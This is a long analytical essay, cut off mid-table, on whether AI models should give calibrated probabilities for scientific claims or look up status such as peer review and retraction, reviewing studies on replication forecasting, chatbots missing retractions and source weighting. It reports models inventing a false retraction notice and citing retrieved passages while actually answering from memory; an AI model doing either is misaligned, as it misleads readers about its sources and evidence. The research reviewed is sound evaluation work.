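A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps by fixed rules. Once a proof passes, a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question. Journal referees rarely check every line, and errors in published proofs sometimes go unnoticed for years.

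This was an unreviewed manuscript from the company whose own model wrote it, which is one of the weakest publication statuses. But the proof was machine-checked, so a model should put the probability that the result is true close to 100%, higher than for many theorems in good journals. Someone who prefers labels can fairly reply that "machine-checked" is also a status, and a very informative one. Even so, a reader who has never heard of proof checkers would need the model to explain how strongly such a check supports the result, and to do that the model has to judge the evidence.

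### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines already point towards models judging how likely a claim is to be true. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Honesty is one of the revised document's five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

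The February 2025 version of the Model Spec ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To do well by that ranking, a model must be confident mostly when it is right.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated about its confidence and accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. This matters most when an official body has taken a position. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, while some aerosol specialists were already arguing that it could be. A model that repeated the official position as settled would have misled people, when by weighing the evidence well it could have told them that the question was open.

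But official bodies are right much more often than wrong, and they employ people who know the evidence well. A model with poor judgement would do more harm by departing from their advice than by repeating it. The case for stating a probability therefore depends on how accurate models' probabilities are.

### How well people and machines predict replications

People are moderately good at predicting whether published claims will replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), part of SCORE, reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, collected in two ways. Replication Markets paid participants for accurate survey answers and let them trade bets on whether a claim would replicate, and the market price served as a forecast. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates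 mathematically.

Mody and colleagues could score the forecasts against only 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of them correctly and repliCATS 68%. (The Center for Open Science gives 76% and 78%, the results of each project's best-performing way of combining the answers.) Each method had about a 76% chance of rating a claim that replicated above one that didn't. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), both beginners and more experienced participants also did better than chance on unreviewed work.

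SCORE's automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three, using methods that included simulated markets and analysis of a paper's arguments. The systems modestly matched the spread of the human experts' ratings but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Adding people to a simulated market seems to help it predict whether scientific findings will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let human traders bet alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. On 30 new outcomes in six fields, the mixed markets mostly matched or beat agent-only markets, with exceptions in marketing and education.

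Later automated forecasts were better, but unevenly so. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition in three rounds from 2025, scoring each team by its average squared error, also known as the Brier score. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures, based on each team's best model:

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Replication rate of the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims |
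|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

In the last round the models still separated strong claims from weak ones fairly well, but their highest probabilities were too high. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, and may have expected a similar rate. The new claims came from health research instead of SCORE, and only 46% of them replicated. Any model that states probabilities faces this problem, because a rate learned in one field can be wrong in another. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, automated forecasts need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. The formula based on p-values scored 0.216 on a different set of findings, so it would not meet that standard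 either.

General-purpose language models have a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 real experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Half of the hypotheses were supported by direct evidence that the models did not see.

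Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which stronger models have since overtaken, gave a random supported hypothesis a higher probability than a random unsupported one about 75% and 74% of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%, mostly because their probabilities were too low. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. The models also changed their probabilities by more than new results justified. Training that rewards accurate probabilities corrected much of this in a smaller model.

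Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, expects errors in the opposite direction. Journals publish far more successes than failures, so a model trained on them may overestimate how often experiments succeed. In a psychology comparison Lee cites, 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Lee proposes using clinical trials to test whether models inherit this bias, but does not run the test. Models could well be too pessimistic about gene experiments and too optimistic about supplements. For now, a model's judgment about which of two claims is better supported deserves more trust than the percentage it gives either one.

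### What a bare probability leaves out

Defenders of status labels object that a reader can check whether a second team ran a trial but cannot check a single probability. If a model gives a claim a 70% probability and the claim turns out to be false, 70% may still have been the right estimate, and only a long record of such forecasts can show whether it was. Weather services add to that record every day, but most scientific claims are never replicated. Confirming that a model's 70% is accurate to within five percentage points would take about 320 claims that the model rated at 70% and that later studies had settled. SCORE replicated 274 claims in total, across all levels of plausibility.

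A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A model might give a 50% chance that a supplement works when nobody has studied it, and the same chance for another supplement when two large trials had conflicting results. One more good trial should change the first probability a lot and the second less, but a reader who sees only "50%" can't tell these cases apart.

Readers may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives the memory supplement a 10% chance of working because of the failed trial with 400 participants. A reader who then sees a news report of that trial, takes it for new evidence and applies Bayes' rule again will end up at about 1%. If the model had mentioned the trial, the reader would have recognised it.

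It may be unclear what the probability refers to. "This supplement improves memory" could mean that it has any effect at all, that it adds two words to a list of 30, or that a second trial would find a significant difference. Tyner and colleagues' thirteen measures show how much such choices matter. SCORE also tested whether papers' results held up when the same analysis was repeated, and when the same data were analyzed in other reasonable ways. The Center for Open Science reports that these properties and replicability are only weakly related, so a single credibility score would combine properties that often don't occur together.

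Most of these objections apply to a probability given alone, and a model can easily add its reasons: "Probably not, perhaps a 10% chance of a noticeable benefit. One trial with 40 people found a small gain, but a later trial with 400 found none." A reader who distrusts the 10% can ignore it and look up the two trials. The two views still differ over what a model should do when it can give a probability but can't name the evidence behind it, which will often happen when it answers from its weights. If nobody has scored the model's forecasts in that field, the reader has little reason to rely on the number, and the model would do better to state that it can't identify a source.

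## The view that status should be looked up, not remembered

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but the status of the papers it learned from can change at any time. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give the example of a 2015 paper on TIGIT, an immune-regulating protein, which the Journal of Clinical Investigation published and then retracted in July 2024 because of falsified data. A model trained in 2023 could have correctly learned that the paper was peer reviewed and had not been retracted, but a year later that answer would have been wrong. People who favour lookup conclude that a model should check a paper's status in an outside record whenever it relies on the paper.

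Preprints change status far more often. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints from six servers to ask their authors to judge AI-generated hypotheses. They also searched for the preprints' titles among journal articles. Journals had already published 47% of the biology preprints posted from 2023 to 2025, 41% of those in medicine, 37% in chemistry and 17% in social science. The true shares are probably higher, since titles often change during revision and many of the 2025 preprints were still under review.

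A model that had learned all of these papers as preprints, and still called them preprints, would mislabel nearly half of the biology ones. Guessing from a paper's field wouldn't help much, because in biology the guess would be wrong almost half the time. Most of these mistakes would do little harm, since peer review leaves most preprints' conclusions intact. Retractions are much rarer, but missing one can matter a great deal.

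A record is also easier to correct than a model. Adding a retraction to a database takes one new entry, while changing what a model has learned takes more training, which may not remove the old claim. For this reason, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues argue in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that checking a model's finished answers is more realistic than changing the model itself. Anyone who doubts the result of a lookup can also repeat the lookup.

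### What the outside records contain

Most journal articles and preprints have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a program can use to look them up. Crossref, a non-profit, registers DOIs for publishers, who send it each paper's title, authors and date. Publishers can also report retractions to Crossref, but many don't. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, therefore keeps its own database, which its staff compile from publishers' websites, scholarly databases and readers' tips.

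Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. At the time, Crossref listed about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch about 43,000, according to the European Association of Science Editors' notice *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they listed about 50,000 distinct retractions. Crossref's own records therefore lacked more than 70% of these, and even the Retraction Watch database lacked about 7,000.

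Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documents a database of retractions that staff update every working day. Each entry gives the dates of the paper and the notice, their DOIs if they have them, and the reasons for the retraction, chosen from a fixed list. A system can use these reasons to tell readers whether a journal withdrew a paper because of falsified data or an authorship dispute. The database also includes reinstatements and, less completely, corrections and expressions of concern (a journal's warnings that a paper may be unreliable). If an entry has no DOI, a program has to match the paper by title or another identifier. *Predicting retracted research* describes a further gap, "stealth retractions", in which a publisher removes a paper without a formal notice.

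Crossref also records which journal article a preprint became, if someone reports the link. Many links are missing, so Crossref wrote a program to find them. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* reports that on a test set, 99% of the program's matches were right and it found 95% of the true matches. The program found 627,000 links when it was run on every preprint in the database. If it was as accurate as on the test set, about 6,000 of those are wrong. The dataset that Crossref (2026) released in February shows whether the article's publisher or the preprint's publisher reported each link, and how confident the program was. But it covers only papers deposited by the end of February 2025, so it was a year out of date when it was released.

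A preprint with no link to a journal version may still have been published. The *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025), which covers 145,517 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv, has a separate "Gray Zone" category for preprints that a journal may have published without a recorded link. Preprint servers' version histories show when authors revised or withdrew a paper, but not whether a journal rejected it, because journals usually keep rejections confidential.

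None of these records lists replications. The failed supplement trial with 400 participants would be an ordinary article with its own DOI, and a program that looked up the original preprint would find no mention of it. This seriously weakens the case for lookup, because a large failed replication should change a reader's mind much more than a lack of peer review.

### From a retrieved page to a labelled answer

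Most of the steps a retrieval system would need are straightforward. The librarian Aaron Tay recommends several in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, and others follow from how the records work.

1. The system finds the DOI of each document it retrieves. If a user uploads a PDF, software tries to extract the DOI from the text.
2. It looks up the DOI in the Retraction Watch data and notes any retraction, correction or expression of concern, with the date and reasons.
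3. If the document is a preprint, the system looks for a linked journal article and checks that as well, because a journal's retraction notice may name only the article.
4. It either drops retracted papers from the results or marks them.
5. It puts the status into the prompt next to the passage, in words such as "retracted in July 2024 for falsified data".
6. After the model has written its answer, ordinary software adds the status to each citation, so that the warning appears even if the model left it out.

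The data for the second step is free. Crossref points out that tools that already read its retractions receive the Retraction Watch entries automatically.

At the fourth step, Tay would drop retracted papers by default and let users ask to see them. Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools can reasonably hide or show retracted papers, but that general chatbots may do better to show them with a clear warning, since people also ask about retracted work for historical reasons. Dropping a paper from the search results also doesn't remove it from the model's weights, so the model could still repeat the finding from memory, with no warning in its context.

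### What models remember about retractions

Retraction is a good test of whether models need to look status up, because the right answer is public and usually clear.

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. The papers had all attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them or critics had seriously questioned them. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and the model gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores. The prompt was about quality, so the model may have had information about some retractions and left it out.

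In a second experiment, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Two-thirds of the answers were yes or leaned that way. Researchers had disproved at least one of the claims more than a decade earlier, though some of the others may well be true, since not every retraction concerns the findings.

In a 2026 study, Thelwall asked three offline models directly about retraction. He used 161 papers from the same collection, all retracted before October 2023, and the models had training data from after that date. Each model read a title and abstract, answered whether the journal had retracted the article, and had to explain why and copy out the notice. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. All three recognised the same 14 papers, and chance would have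 produced fewer than one such agreement, so they weren't guessing at random. All three missed 125 of the retractions.

When a model recognised a retraction, it usually got the details wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the real notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. For one sound article, a model invented an entire retraction notice that falsely alleged plagiarism and named a journal that had never published the article.

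Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and false alarms were rare. When the models saw only titles and abstracts, they gave about 48,800 usable answers, and 28 of those wrongly claimed a retraction. On average, the three models recognised 15% of retractions and raised false alarms for about 0.06% of unretracted articles, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of retraction by about 260. If journals have retracted one paper in 500, a "yes" raises the probability that a paper was retracted from 0.2% to roughly a third. A "no" is very weak evidence, because it lowers the probability only to 0.17%. These figures overstate how well the models would do on typical retractions, because Thelwall deliberately chose famous ones.

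These models also could not make up for poor recall by reading the papers for mistakes. When Thelwall asked them whether full articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from each journal tested. Thelwall checked a few of the reported errors by hand and found that some were real but minor and others were not errors.

Chatbots in another study recognised more retractions but raised many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list contained Joachim Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers, his 50 most cited intact papers and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. Boldt, a German researcher, tops the site's ranking of authors by retractions. On average the chatbots identified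 fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly marked almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers, which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation.

Three months later, Metze's team tried seven of the chatbots again. Some now described papers as "worth double-checking" instead of giving a yes or no. Metze considers such answers useless, and they leave the reader to do the checking that the chatbot was supposed to do.

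### Tools that search also miss retractions

The obvious remedy for such poor memory is to let the model search. Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, including several that search the web or a database of papers. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted very recently. For each paper, they asked each tool twice to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and report whether the journal had retracted it and why.

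| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers used without a warning in topic overviews (of 15) | Ratings that changed on the second try (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

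The bottom three are the ones marketed for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several such tools use fixed databases that their makers seldom update from sources such as PubMed, but they couldn't check this. Their scoring was strict, since one wrong answer out of five meant failure and "heavily criticized" didn't count as "retracted". With only 15 papers, the difference between eight and six means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for three research tools failing on every paper.

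Research tools also did badly in a test by MIT Technology Review, described in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduced. Of 21 retracted papers, Consensus used 18 in its answers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus has since added retraction data.

Better search can even increase a model's reliance on retracted papers if nothing checks their status. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers only because it didn't find them.

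Tay's tests help explain why research tools miss some retractions. He tried several tools on two retracted papers, one that many scientists had criticised and one whose retraction drew almost no discussion. Ai2 ScholarQA reported the well-known retraction but missed the little-discussed one, probably because it relied on what later articles said about each paper. Undermind did the opposite. Its record of the little-discussed paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, and its record of the well-known one apparently did not. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web, found the little-discussed retraction through a Retraction Watch post.

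In other cases the warning was already in the system but missing from the answer. Scite's ordinary search page marked the famous paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, and ChatGPT and Gemini both summarised it without a warning. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* found that Elicit also left out the retraction when it summarised a retracted paper, although the word "RETRACTED" ran through the text it displayed.

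Each test covered only one or two papers, so the tests can't show how often each fault occurs. But they show that finding a paper and checking its status are separate jobs, and that many tools did only the first. Scopus AI, which filters out retracted papers, never showed Tay the famous retracted paper. The failures are a reason to build the missing steps, and particularly to have ordinary software attach the warning. They are also evidence against the assumption that a chatbot with web access has solved the problem.

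Nearly all of these results come from tools available in 2025. Newer tools may do better, but they still make mistakes of this kind. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that its journal had retracted in April 2017, and described it as peer reviewed. When they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, it offered the paper with the falsified data as the "one authoritative citation" to use.

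### Citations that did not produce the answer

Even an accurate label on a cited page can mislead if the model got the claim from somewhere else. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models cite a retrieved page while answering from memory. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and picked out a fact, typically a date, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that fact throughout the passages with a false one, for example changing 1962 to 1990, and asked again. If the model now answered 1990, it was using the passages, and if it still answered 1962, it was using its memory.

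The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for the version with 14 billion, and it was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, even though the passages no longer contained the date the model gave. Abbas and colleagues also tested a standard program that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it was no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

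The rates depend on how wrong the false date looks. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the date was two to five years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. It also sometimes gave the false date but said the source seemed mistaken, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

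In the case of the memory supplement, a model could be trained on dozens of news stories saying that the capsule "boosts memory". It could then retrieve the journal article, which reports a slight gain in a small sample, but repeat the stronger claim from the news and cite the article. The status software would correctly add "peer reviewed", so an exaggeration from a press release would appear to have a journal's approval. To prevent this, the system would also have to check that the article makes the claim as worded. The automatic check that Abbas and colleagues tried couldn't reliably spot even a wrong date, which is a simpler task.

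Software can't look up a paper's status when neither the question nor the answer identifies a paper. This can happen when a user asks "Does this supplement improve memory?" and the model answers from its weights. The system could search for papers afterwards, but they might not be the ones behind the answer. It could instead search before answering any scientific question, which would take more time and money. That would bring the relevant papers and their status into the prompt, but the model would still have to decide how much weight to give a paper marked as retracted or unreviewed.

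## Whether models recognise evidential status and give it weight

Looking up a paper's status helps only if the model takes that status into account. When a model answers from its weights and the prompt doesn't indicate how well a claim is supported, the model also has to recognise this itself. Researchers have studied recognition mainly by examining models' internal workings, and they have studied whether models use this information mainly by measuring how much different sources change a model's answers.

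### Evidence grades in the activations of 22 models

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information, researchers train a linear probe on them. For each possible label k, such as "high" or "low" evidence, the probe computes

score for k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w_k and the constant b_k come from training on labelled examples. The probe then turns the scores into probabilities. The language model itself stays unchanged. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the activations contain information about the label, though the model may make no use of it.

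In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used probes to test whether models represent how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. The experiments, run in June 2026, covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters: 12 general models, six adapted to medicine and four trained to reason. The 20,611 claims came from four sources, whose evidence grades Tayebi Arasteh converted to one scale.

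| Source of the claims | Claims | How the grade was set |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank on a risk-of-bias score: top band moderate, middle low, bottom very low |
| Medical practices that a trial later overturned | 395 | The apparent grade before the reversal, nearly always high |
| US Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Strength of the task force's finding: high, moderate or low |
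| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The task force's letter grade: A high, B moderate, C low, D or I very low |

(Risk of bias is a judgement of how far flaws in a trial's design, such as poor randomisation, could have distorted its result.)

Tayebi Arasteh fed each claim to a model and recorded the activations at the last token. The probe was trained on 14,425 claims, the best layer was chosen using another 3,093, and the results come from the remaining 3,093.

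The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the grade "low", it is the chance that the probe gives a random low-grade claim a higher "low" score than a random claim of another grade. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC of the 22 models was 71.8% (range 69.5% to 75.7%). Probes trained on shuffled labels had a median of 44.8%.

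The models did no better than guessing when Tayebi Arasteh asked them to state each claim's grade. The median model was right 22.2% of the time, against 25% for picking one of the four grades at random. Putting eight graded examples in the prompt didn't help (21.8%). These figures exclude six models that, without examples, either gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the answer format.

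The probes graded about 47% of claims correctly, which suggests that models contain a lot of information that their answers leave out. Accuracy favours the probes, though, because they could learn from their training data how common each grade was, and the models weren't given this information. Of the test claims, 48.5% had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have been more accurate than most of the probes. A fairer comparison uses rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The median correlation with the true grade was 0.34 for the probes, −0.03 for the stated grades, and 0.08 for the grades stated after the models were shown examples.

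The models also faced a nearly impossible task. For 96% of the claims, the right answer depended on how one trial ranked for risk of bias among the others in the collection. A sentence about a trial's result rarely reveals how well the trial was designed, so a careful doctor who saw only that sentence might score near chance too. The gap between probes and stated grades is real, but it is weak evidence that the models are keeping back something they know. (It is also different from the reporting gap, which compares a direct question with an ordinary answer.)

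### How much the wording explains

Tayebi Arasteh then checked whether the probes had found anything beyond vocabulary. A simple program that used no language model predicted each claim's grade from counts of its words and short strings of letters, giving more weight to the rarer ones. Its AUROC was 78.9%, higher than that of the best probe. Adding the activations to these counts did not improve the predictions for any of the 22 models. After Tayebi Arasteh statistically removed everything the word-based score could predict, the correlation between the probes' scores and the true grades fell to 0.11 and was not significant in any model.

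Wording could therefore supply the entire signal. Hedges were not the main cue, since a program given only each claim's length, hedge density and word frequency scored about 11 points below the probes. Topic and house style probably matter more. The task forces write their findings in set phrases, and trials of new drugs are described in different words from trials of exercise. When Tayebi Arasteh kept to a single source, where style varies less, the AUROC dropped to about 60%.

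A probe that detects evidential strength in general should also work on a grading system it wasn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third, and the AUROC was 52%, no better than chance. This is a demanding test, because a task force's recommendation and a trial's risk of bias are different things. Testing probes on medical topics excluded from their training gave a median AUROC of 58%. Results for individual topics ranged from 39% for excessive drinking to 100% for cardiovascular disease, and the very high scores arose where the probe could identify the source instead of the strength of the evidence.

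The probe also performed best on the smallest model. Among six Qwen3 models built in the same way, the AUROC fell from 75.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4% at 14 billion, then rose slightly at 32 billion. If the probes were detecting medical knowledge, they should have performed better on larger models. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that a small model's activations reflect the words themselves more closely, which would make a vocabulary signal easier to extract.

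The probes might also have detected truth rather than support. Across the whole collection, the direction in the activations that tracks evidence grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 84%. When Tayebi Arasteh built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 50%, which is chance level. This suggests that grade and truth are separate in the activations. But nearly all of the low-grade claims in the balanced set came from one collection of trial results, and the high-grade claims came from elsewhere. A probe separated the two grades almost perfectly (99.9%), but it may largely have detected a difference in style between the sources.

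Tayebi Arasteh pushed the activations of six models along the grade direction while they generated text. This changed the certainty they expressed no more than a push in a random direction did. The signal can still help developers flag weakly supported claims for a human to check, with an AUROC of 69%, but a program that counts words would do about as well and cost much less to run.

### How far a named source moves an answer

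The benchmark Learn2Discern tests whether models take into account who makes a claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, July 2026) reports about 670,000 three-step trials of 13 models on this benchmark.

1. The model answers a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.
2. A second message names a news outlet and gives that outlet's supposed answer, which is the true number multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
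3. The model answers again.

Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 132 real outlets, with equal numbers of more and less reliable ones at each of three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combine several existing sets of ratings. The outlets never made the claims, so a reliable outlet was as likely as an unreliable one to appear next to a wrong number.

The update is the absolute difference between the model's two answers. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the outlet's reliability, so it is positive when a model changes its answer more for more reliable outlets. Across all models, the update had almost no correlation with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

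These correlations pool questions with very different units, from percentages to national statistics, which alone would hide some of the source's effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. This measure also leans towards 50%, because ties counted as half and models often didn't change their answer. Even so, an outlet's reliability evidently made very little difference.

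A second score, truth discernment, measures whether models move more when the new number is better than their own. The improvement on offer is

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54, so its error is 4. Adopting a claim of 53 would reduce the error to 1, an improvement of 3, while adopting a claim of 40 would increase it to 14, an improvement of −10. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between this improvement and the size of the update.

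| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
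| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |

Newer models have superseded all 13, including GPT-5, the most recent, but the trend within the table is still informative. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Knowing more helps a model spot implausible numbers, but it doesn't seem to make the model pay more attention to where a number came from.

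Models that started with a wrong answer moved further from the truth in 22% of all trials and closer to it in 21%. Models made the best use of outside claims on sets of questions where they already knew most of the answers, which is where they least need help.

### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model could ignore reliability because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. To test which, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers more for more reliable outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they knew a fair amount about reliability. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, although they had been told to follow those ratings. Both correlations are well below 1, so both problems contribute.

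The second figure may be too high. The models saw the claim before they rated the outlet, so they may have given an outlet a low rating because its number looked wrong. Source discernment under this prompt was only 0.09 when measured against the published scores.

Models also kept more of their correct answers when Ashkinaze and colleagues first asked them to consider whether their original answer was right. Reasoning step by step improved two measures of truth discernment. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating made them more sensitive to reliability, but they then changed their answers too readily, including correct ones. In a separate check on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, it made no difference whether the prompt presented the claim as something the outlet had said or as the result of the model's own web search.

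In an earlier test, models similarly failed to act on their judgements about sources. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In one fan-fiction story, a character recalls that a government agency has a budget of $9.5 billion. Each model received one such document among 15 irrelevant ones and had to answer a question such as what the agency's budget was. Its instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if it wasn't confident. All the models tested failed to abstain more than 35% of the time, and most of them repeated the dubious figure nearly every time. Yet when asked separately, every model could correctly say which sources were better.

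The scoring rewards only abstention, so an answer such as "a fan-fiction story gives $9.5 billion" would apparently count as a failure, even though it states the claim's status accurately. Models did much better when an encyclopaedia article gave a different figure, which suggests that they recognise a poor source but tend not to leave a question unanswered. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the others, though newer models have since replaced these too.

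Performance fell when Ahdritz and Kleiman switched to 413 pairs of real news articles, each with a Reuters report and an article on the same topic from an unreliable site. They suggest this happened because the two articles in a pair were too similar in style. A preprint and its journal version are usually much more similar than that, so a model that judges sources by style would have almost no way to tell them apart.

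Most people want chatbots to weigh sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 US chatbot users in two waves, but their results on sources come only from the second wave of 144 because the example in the first had a wording problem. Of those 144, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source. If a chatbot didn't, 83% said they would trust it less and 84% said they would be less likely to use it for factual questions. Smaller majorities of the full sample agreed that a chatbot should move more towards claims that are closer to the truth (93%) and should keep correct answers when a source contradicts them (84%), but a chatbot can follow those two principles only if it already has a good idea of the answer. These are stated intentions, and people who read news articles with preprint notices changed their views much less than such answers would suggest.

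### "Someone said"

The Learn2Discern trials always named an outlet. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a simpler contrast in October 2026, and included much newer models. Each item describes an everyday scene and a hypothesis about it, then adds one new sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less certain. The new sentence follows either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gives a probability for the hypothesis, and Jhang measures

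movement = (probability after a supporting sentence − probability after an opposing sentence) ÷ 2

Jhang tested 13 models, two of them in two ways, making 15 setups. When the prompt presented the sentence as fact, the average movement was between 16 and 29 percentage points. In 13 setups, "someone said" reduced that movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or 11% to 37%. Jhang found no clear reduction in the other two, which used gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5 4B.

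| Model | Movement when stated as fact (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) | Moves in the wrong direction, fact and hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|
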